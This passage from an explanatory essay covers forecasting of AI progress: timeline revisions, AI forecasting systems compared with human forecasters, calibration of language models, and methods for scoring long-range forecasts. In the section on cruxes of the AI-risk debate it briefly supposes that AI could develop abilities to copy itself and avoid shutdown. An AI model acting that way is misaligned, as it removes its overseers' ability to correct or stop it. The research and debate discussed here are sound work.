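The 10th percentiles are within five months of one another, while the 90th percentiles are up to 40 years apart. Some of the difference comes from the inputs each author chose, but doubt about the model can also push the 90th percentile later. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave nearly a 90% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered it to 80% to allow for whatever the model left out, which moved the 90th percentile about 15 years later, to 2050.

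Even these intervals leave out the chance that governments or companies slow AI progress, because they are based on the assumption that AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone forecasting when an automated coder will actually exist has to account for that possible delay as well.

### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the authors moved their forecasts sharply earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In December 2025 the group had moved its dates later because it had come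 to expect a smaller speedup from AI.

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress, the August model assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. If METR's figures are right, the result was above the upper end of a 90% interval made three months earlier.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean AI systems that, working alone, would be worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50%, and his coauthors had expected it later. The new forecast is also much narrower around its center. If more than half of the probability falls in one calendar year, a 50% interval can be less than a year wide. They are less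 certain about AI that could do all white-collar work, and their estimates of the chance that it will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and their median dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest median came from running the August model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to update a basically sound model, but it discarded at least 96% of the futures, and a surprise that large is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had given the model a 90% probability of being right and given the other 10% to an alternative under which such a speed-up had a 40% chance. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should raise the alternative's probability to about 53%. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in their model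 but could not reach firm conclusions about what had gone wrong.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR's 80% was a guess, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version of the report, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. If AI accounted for only 40% of the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.4 times.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the true contribution is probably smaller still. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power as they become more productive. Tadepalli also distrusts the staff polls behind some estimates, in which Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Even a sevenfold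 speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues. Tadepalli calculates that this implies people work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast, but thinks the true effect is somewhat larger.

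The OpenAI figures make the narrow November forecast hard to accept as it stands, though they don't refute METR's estimate, because they come from a different company and are also opinions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date. A forecaster who finds METR's account the most likely can reasonably move the median to 2027 or 2028. If they also give Tadepalli's slower account 20% weight, the upper end of their 90% interval depends almost entirely on how long they think automation would take in that case.

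## AI systems as forecasters of AI

Language models can now supply some of the judgment needed to choose past cases, trends and weights. The best AI forecasting systems predict current events about as well as skilled people do. Their record on technical progress is weaker, but it shows that a forecaster can be useful even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

### How a forecasting system works

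A language model that answers a question in one attempt lacks recent news and may give a different answer the next time. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater to address both problems. Ten copies of a model research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches, using earlier results to decide what to look up next, and then gives a probability. A supervising copy finds the points on which the ten disagree, such as how often similar events have happened, and runs more searches to settle them. Its answer replaces the average of the ten probabilities only if it reports high confidence in the change. Finally, a formula moves the probability away from 50%.

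On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, each stage improved the Brier score (lower is better):

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.118 |
| Average of ten attempts | 0.114 |
| After the supervisor's searches | 0.113 |
| Complete system, with the final correction | 0.108 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.111 |

Averaging helps because the Brier score squares errors. A system that answers 0% half the time and 100% the other half scores 0.5 on average, while its average answer of 50% always scores 0.25. The supervisor's extra searches matter because when Alur and colleagues had a model read the ten forecasts and choose a final number without further searches, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the plain average.

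The first searches matter even more on questions that are still unresolved. In August 2025, the system forecast open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within days. On those 64, it scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

The final correction is necessary because language models hedge on questions like these. Asked whether a swimmer's 14-year-old world record would last another month, one model worked out that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. It then lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unknowns. Alur and colleagues think this habit comes from training on human feedback, and they found that changing the instructions did little to stop it. They used a version of Platt scaling, which raises the odds (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) to a fixed power:

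new odds = old odds^1.73

This turns 60% into 67%, 85% into 95% and 97% into 99.8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It makes a forecast worse if the original was on the wrong side of 50%. The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Alur and colleagues got only about half as much improvement from settings chosen on a different set of questions as from settings fitted to ForecastBench.

### Contests with human forecasters

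The scores in the table come from a backtest, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. The testers try to hide later news from the system, but some can leak through. One search that was supposed to stop at July 2024 returned a company's share price from July 2025, because the web page displayed a live price. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. Their system's score barely changed when they replaced its forecast on every suspicious question with 50%. But on another set of questions, one OpenAI model seemed to be the best they had tried until they found that 17% of its searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions.

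Live contests avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus has run a series of them since 2024, comparing a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots and hiding the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

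| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, because the contests are small. In the spring, Metaculus had 99 shared questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from the bots trailing by 4.9 points to leading by 2.4. The bots did better than the professionals on the 21 numeric questions, the type closest to interval forecasting, but 21 questions are too few to rely on.

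Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) in August, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He works with a company that makes such agents.

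The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly found in July 2026 that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the two groups had answered different questions and it had to adjust for this statistically. It planned to collect new human predictions in the fall.

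Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. It also objected that AI systems may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench shows them, and cited an earlier model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also pointed to the professionals' large leads in Metaculus' contests, but the 2026 results no longer support that argument.

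The objection about copying has held up better. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with open methods, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices they had been given. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted the price, and none did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. The Bridgewater system is evidence that AI can do more than copy, since it beat the market on ForecastBench's market questions without seeing prices (0.085 against 0.096). It lost to the market on a harder set (0.126 against 0.111), but a weighted average of the two did better than either. Many questions about AI progress have no active market, so a system that depends on prices will be least useful for those questions.

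### Forecasts of technical progress

One Metaculus question was about how AI bots would rank in one of the platform's quarterly contests. According to Metaculus, the professional forecasters gave the outcome that occurred a 0.7% chance, while the bots gave it 81%. The professionals had put too much weight on the bots' poor early ranks of 277th and 299th. The bots had failed to find those ranks and were optimistic about AI, so their success here is weak evidence of skill.

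*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, covering 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. Six models had to predict whether particular results would appear by a given date, and the results included both real findings and altered versions. No model was right more than 53% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have been right 57% of the time. The models were also overconfident, with typical gaps of 16 to 31 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy.

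When the models were asked to name the month in which an advance would appear, they usually named one that was too late. The median error ranged from four months for one model to 26 for another. Part of this error comes from the test's design, because Wu and colleagues could count only advances that had already happened. Even a well-calibrated forecaster's predictions would seem too late on such a sample, as in Alexander's early check of the 2022 survey.

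One of their questions doesn't have this flaw, because they asked it before anyone knew the answer. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%, and the models predicted when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is a single question, but human forecasters have made the same error on many benchmarks.

The six models predicted dates better in AI than in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine. Some were already old by 2026, including GPT-4o, the only one Wu and colleagues compared with people. GPT-4o answered 52.5% of yes-or-no questions about AI advances correctly, while people with the same evidence answered 73% correctly.

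### Ranking well while being miscalibrated

A forecaster ranks events well if those that happen tend to get higher probabilities than those that don't, whether or not the probabilities are calibrated. For example, a forecaster who gives 90% to every event that happens and 80% to every event that doesn't ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. It is also possible to be calibrated without ranking events at all, by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share that happen.

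Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a striking case of good ranking with bad calibration. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They later removed 13 that someone had already solved or that had faulty wording. For the other 87, the model's average stated chance was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. By September 1 it had solved nine, with computer-checked proofs:

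| Stated chance | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model solved nine conjectures, which is impressive, but the probabilities it gave were far too high. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly finished proof. Letting it pick the problems probably made its overconfidence worse, because it would have picked many whose difficulty it had underestimated.

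The ranking was still informative. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. The 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75% included four of the nine solved problems, while 17 problems chosen at random would include about two.

Recalibration changes the probabilities but keeps their order. The simplest method is to replace each forecast with the success rate the table shows for forecasts like it, so if this model gives a similar problem 85% in the future, a mathematician would write down 38%. Applied to the same 87 problems, this would lower the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.083. Giving every problem the overall success rate of 10% would lower it to 0.093, so most of the improvement comes from lowering the probabilities, and the ranking adds a little more. Both scores are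 optimistic because the forecasts were corrected using the same outcomes they are scored against.

The correction has to come from similar questions and a similar model. The formula that improved the Bridgewater system's forecasts would raise this model's average forecast from 62% to about 70%, because it was meant for a system that is too cautious. A stronger model might solve half of these conjectures, and the old table would then make its forecasts much too low. The overall success rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 18.5%, because there were only nine successes.

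Studies of other questions about AI also find that language models rank outcomes usefully. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that language models correctly predict which of two AI systems will score higher on a benchmark 77% to 80% of the time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results.

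Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because when a score moved by two units, Opus had predicted a move of about 1.2 on average. But a calibrated forecaster would show the same pattern, since the largest changes are partly due to things nobody could foresee. To test calibration, we need the average actual change for a given predicted change. Dividing the share of variation explained (0.49) by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report (0.61) gives about 0.8, so when Opus predicted a change of one unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8 units. Its predictions were therefore somewhat too large, and multiplying them by 0.8 would correct them.

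Language models' ranges seem to need correction too. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Their central estimates were close, but their ranges of plausible values contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The human experts in McKenzie and colleagues' study also gave ranges that were too narrow.

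### When everyone consults the same models

Averaging many people's forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. Suppose 100 forecasters are each typically off by 10 points. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by 1 point. If every pair of forecasters' errors has a correlation of 0.5, for example because they all consulted similar models, the average will typically be off by about 7 points, and adding more forecasters will hardly help.

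*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. The comparison exaggerates how alike the models are, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two forecasters who independently gave random numbers between 40% and 60% for a series of coin flips would have errors with a correlation of 0.99.

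Evidence that doesn't rely on that measure supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that the strongest models make very similar forecasts, and recommends combining models whose errors differ. Checking a forecast with the three best models may therefore add little to checking it with one.

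It is unclear how far these errors have spread to people. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and found no clear sign that the crowd had moved toward the models' answers more than the facts justified. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and it covered only ChatGPT's first months, when few forecasters relied on such tools. People can pick up an AI's habits, as when the novices who practiced with a cautious AI became less extreme.

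If the leading AI models all predict that a benchmark score will rise later than it does, as they did with OSWorld, people who consult different models will agree on a date that is too late and may take their agreement as a reason to narrow their intervals. Forecasters can protect themselves somewhat by writing down their own range before consulting a model, and survey organizers can ask respondents which models they used.

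## Questions that cannot be scored for years

AI bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters in contests whose questions resolve within months. Other questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, may stay open for decades. Forecasters get no feedback on them in the meantime, and readers have to decide how much to trust a forecast long before anyone can score it.

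### What makes a forecast hard to test

Some forecasts are hard to test only because the date is far away. If a forecaster's 90% interval for the arrival of human-level AI ends in 2070, nobody can show before then that it ended too early. Other forecasts concern an event that can happen only once, so even the outcome provides little evidence about the forecaster. If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, they may have misjudged it, or their estimate may have been sound, since one in five such events happens.

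People may still argue about the answer to a vaguely worded question after its deadline has passed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) refers to a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could settle it without asking what its words mean. Few questions about AGI pass. The organizers of the 2022 tournament avoided this problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. This question can be scored, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

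If the worst outcomes happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together people with opposing views, defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse is unrecoverable if the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

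Ordinary scoring rules don't work for forecasts of human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is q but reports p. The Brier score can be applied only if someone survives, so the expected penalty is (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p is zero, whatever the forecaster believes, so every forecaster can get the best expected score by denying the risk. A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, has the same flaw, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

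Market prices are also a poor guide to the probability of any distant event. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay at most 31 cents today for a contract that pays $1 in 24 years, even if the event is certain. Unless the exchange pays interest, the price will be far below the probability.

### How little a short record proves

Since the outcomes are years away, people look at a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, but such records are usually too short to show much. Three misses in ten 90% intervals, for example, are only weak evidence that a forecaster is overconfident. An examiner would need nearly 80 independent intervals to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated one.

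Questions about AI are not independent, because one advance can raise many results at once. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information about a forecaster's average error as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. When n errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the variance of their average is the variance of a single error divided by n. When the errors have correlation ρ, the part they share doesn't cancel, and the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent.

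| Number of questions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If AI questions have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, forty of them provide about as much information as three independent questions, and 360 more add almost nothing. The equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

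These numbers apply to checking whether someone tends to forecast too high or too low. The hit rate is somewhat easier to check, because a common influence can shift many results in the same direction without moving them outside their intervals. If errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, a calibrated forecaster's misses have a correlation of only about 0.06. Forty questions are then worth about 12 independent ones, still far fewer than 80.

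More benchmarks from the same year therefore add little to a forecaster's record, while questions from different years, or whose outcomes have different causes, add more. But a record that takes many years to build may reflect methods the forecaster has since abandoned. Todd, for instance, used to forecast halfway between two trends but stopped after some large misses, so those misses are weaker evidence about the accuracy of Todd's current forecasts.

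### Whether calibration carries over

A long record on short-range questions helps only if the skill carries over to long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

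This does not show that short-range skill is irrelevant. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions measure accuracy only roughly. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15. A strong correlation would have shown which view of the long-term risks the accurate forecasters held, but they could all still have been wrong about 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute can compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight.

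Prediction markets provide far more data. In *The knowability of the future* (*PNAS*, 2026), Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues analyzed about a million resolved forecasts from four platforms, covering twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. Overall, events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. According to a Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant information was still missing. They became more accurate later mainly because people got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

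The economist Alex Tabarrok was unsurprised and impressed, writing of the markets' overall calibration in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is too easy a standard, since a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance would meet it. Decker applied a harder test, comparing the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts, and found that the markets consistently beat every rival except sports betting.

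Good calibration overall can also hide opposite errors. If events given a 70% chance happen 80% of the time in one field and 60% of the time in another, the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated in a study that combines equal numbers from both. Dickerson and colleagues found errors of this kind. According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events connected with elections.

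The result for technology seems to contradict the record on AI benchmarks, where most forecasters expected too little progress. Both could be true if the technology category contains many questions about product launches and company deadlines, which tend to slip. In that case, lowering benchmark forecasts to correct for the general bias would make them worse.

Calibration also changes with the time left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people bet real money, to measure how far prices were from the actual frequencies. Le's measure is a power to which one has to raise the market's odds to correct them, as in the formula that improved the Bridgewater system's forecasts. A power of 1 means the prices were right, and a higher one means they were too close to 50%. These are the figures for Kalshi:

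| Subject | Less than an hour left | One to two days left | More than a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

With more than a month left, a price of 70 cents meant a probability of about 81% on a political contract and about 69% on an entertainment contract. Weather prices were too extreme in the last hour and too cautious a month ahead, so a trader who applied the short-range correction to the long-range prices would make them worse.

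The crowd was too unsure at long range, which is the opposite of overprecision. But "more than a month" is still very short compared with an AI timeline, and none of Le's six subjects is AI. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets did worse than simple rules on epidemics, a subject that traders who do well on elections and finance typically know little about. These results suggest that calibration is specific to a kind of question and a time range, and that forecasters have to establish it again for each new kind.

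### Long-range forecasts that have resolved

The most direct way to find out how well people forecast decades ahead is to check old forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in 2019 for the funder Open Philanthropy, looking at forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, says that it was difficult to learn much of value from them, partly because people had often stated them too imprecisely to be judged. Even a clearly worded forecast can't be used to check calibration if it doesn't include a probability.

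As part of this work, Muehlhauser had also commissioned a study of long-range forecasts. The researchers had already done a large and unusually transparent review of old predictions, and they registered their plan for the new study in advance. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that these results were hard to learn from too.

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked experts to estimate the probability of events within 5, 10 and 25 years, such as particular countries declaring themselves nuclear powers. By 2022 the 25-year questions had resolved. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes in national borders. Accuracy fell over longer periods, and it fell faster on subjects where expertise had not helped with short-range forecasts.

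This is some evidence that short-range results can indicate where long-range forecasts deserve more trust. If specialists can't beat generalists over five years, there is little reason to expect their knowledge to help over 25. But Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think. The researchers also chose things that rarely change, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes quickly, so it is much harder to forecast.

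They also tested how much the results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts against events that might have happened. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The results therefore depend partly on which course history took, even with a record collected over 25 years.

Forecasters can check now whether their probabilities for different periods are consistent. If a risk stays the same from year to year, its total over T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, where f is the risk in one year. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war adds up to 63% over a century. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate, and some seem to give the same number for any period. If the yearly risk is constant, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of some AI disaster within five years should give 19%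 for ten years and 41% for 25. A forecaster who says 12% and 15% instead has either made a mistake or thinks the danger will mostly pass. Asking which it is can improve the forecast today, although consistent numbers can still all be wrong.

### Paying forecasters before the outcome is known

Researchers have also looked for ways to reward careful answers when there is no outcome to score. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters earn money by predicting the median forecast of another skilled group, which is trying to predict theirs, and the two groups can't communicate. A forecaster who expects the other group to get close to the truth can best predict its answer by estimating the truth. The organizers can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

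The method penalizes forecasters for using knowledge the other group lacks. In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad as early as it did. A forecaster who rightly thought this was likely, but could predict the superforecasters' answer, would have scored best by answering 2.3%. When experts disagree, the best-scoring answer also depends heavily on which experts are in the other group.

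In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a "Bayesian truth serum". Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of experts will call an AI catastrophe likely, and 30% do. "Likely" then scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, which is 0.41, and "unlikely" scores the natural logarithm of 70/80, which is −0.13. People also lose points if their predictions about the others are wrong.

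Honest answers score well under this rule because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose the arguments for a catastrophe persuade either 70% or 30% of the experts who read them, with equal probability. A persuaded expert will think there is a 70% chance that most others are persuaded too, and will predict that 58% of experts are persuaded. An unpersuaded expert will predict 42%. Each expert therefore expects those who disagree to underestimate how common the expert's own view is. If everyone else is honest, the persuaded expert can expect 0.07 points for the honest answer and −0.22 for the opposite one.

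The truth serum rewards honest answers, which can still be wrong. It also assumes that everyone would draw the same conclusions from the same information. People who disagree about AI often start from different assumptions about how fast the world can change, so the guarantee that honesty is rewarded may fail on the questions where it would be most useful. Respondents also have to believe that the method rewards honesty, and it is hard to explain why it does to anyone who hasn't worked through the mathematics.

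A third method, surrogate scoring, has already been used to pay forecasters. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes surveys in which people estimated whether a repeat study would confirm a published finding. The organizers ranked people on each batch of ten claims and paid the top four $80, $40, $20 and $20, without waiting for the repeat studies.

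Surrogate scoring uses other participants' predictions to build a stand-in for the outcome, then corrects for how often the stand-in is wrong. If it is wrong 20% of the time, a forecast of 70% receives a corrected Brier penalty of −0.04 when the stand-in is "yes" and 0.62 when it is "no". When the true answer is "yes", the stand-in is also "yes" 80% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.09, the same as the ordinary Brier penalty.

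The calculation works only if the organizers know the 20%, and they have to infer it from how participants' answers agree and disagree. If many people make the same mistake, their agreement makes the stand-in look more reliable than it is. This is a serious weakness in AI forecasting, where most people have missed in the same direction. Reciprocal scoring and the truth serum have the same weakness, because they too compare people's answers only with one another.

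### Near-term questions that would change long-term beliefs

Another approach is to find questions that resolve soon and whose answers would change people's minds about the distant future. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were "concerned" experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The other 11, the "skeptics", were nine superforecasters and two experts.

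Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for such questions, which the institute calls cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of what followed:

| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
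| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but the debate may not have been the cause. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

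One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

The expected change is so small partly because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to shift their forecast in a particular direction. If they did, they should change it now. The institute's example of a fairly good crux involves a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and the chance of the crux event at 20%. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, and the weighted average of the two is still 25%. The crux is valuable to this person because it has a one in five chance of changing their estimate a lot, although most of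 the time the estimate will hardly change.

Both camps can also change their views in the same direction and end up nearly as far apart as before. If METR finds dangerous abilities, the skeptics will become more worried, but the concerned may too. If it finds none, the concerned will relax, but the skeptics may as well. The camps' best cruxes were also mostly different. The concerned cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics cared about new lethal technologies and evidence of AI seeking power.

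Many of the questions that forecasters practice on, including AI's near-term effects on the economy and its progress in many abilities, did not make good cruxes. So a skeptic who has since been surprised by benchmark scores may have barely changed their forecast for 2100. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be reasonable, since a respected colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it also means everyone in a group could wait for the others to change first.

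The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how AI experts in general would respond to such a debate. The institute invites others to find better cruxes, but the participants' answers suggest why these may be rare. The two camps nearly agree about the next thousand years and disagree mostly about how soon the harm would come. Events before 2030 can only partly reveal that timing.

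### Untested kinds of question

AI forecasts are now so cheap that people can request them on questions no prediction market would host. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists kinds of question that AI systems may not forecast as well as their good record suggests. One is the conditional question, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Governments need conditional forecasts because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a 20% chance of an event doesn't tell an official whether a particular policy would change that chance. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and it is now preparing a new test.

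Conditional questions also can't be scored when the condition isn't met. For example, a forecast of how the stock market would do if the Democrats won can't be checked if they lose. Prediction markets then have to refund the bets, which is one reason they seldom offer such questions.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what caused what. Suppose forecasters think an AI disaster is more likely in worlds where governments restrict AI. The restrictions might increase the risk, or governments might impose them only after seeing signs of danger. A forecaster can separate these explanations by comparing worlds with the same warning signs but different policies. Ten yes-or-no background factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of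 how well it works.

Researchers can't check a causal forecast by replaying history, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, which gives the true distribution of results for each choice. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander hopes that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions will be similar in both.

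Alexander's list also includes forecasts of AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts think such misses don't show a flaw in the forecasters' methods, but the record since 2022 makes it hard to blame all the misses on bad luck.

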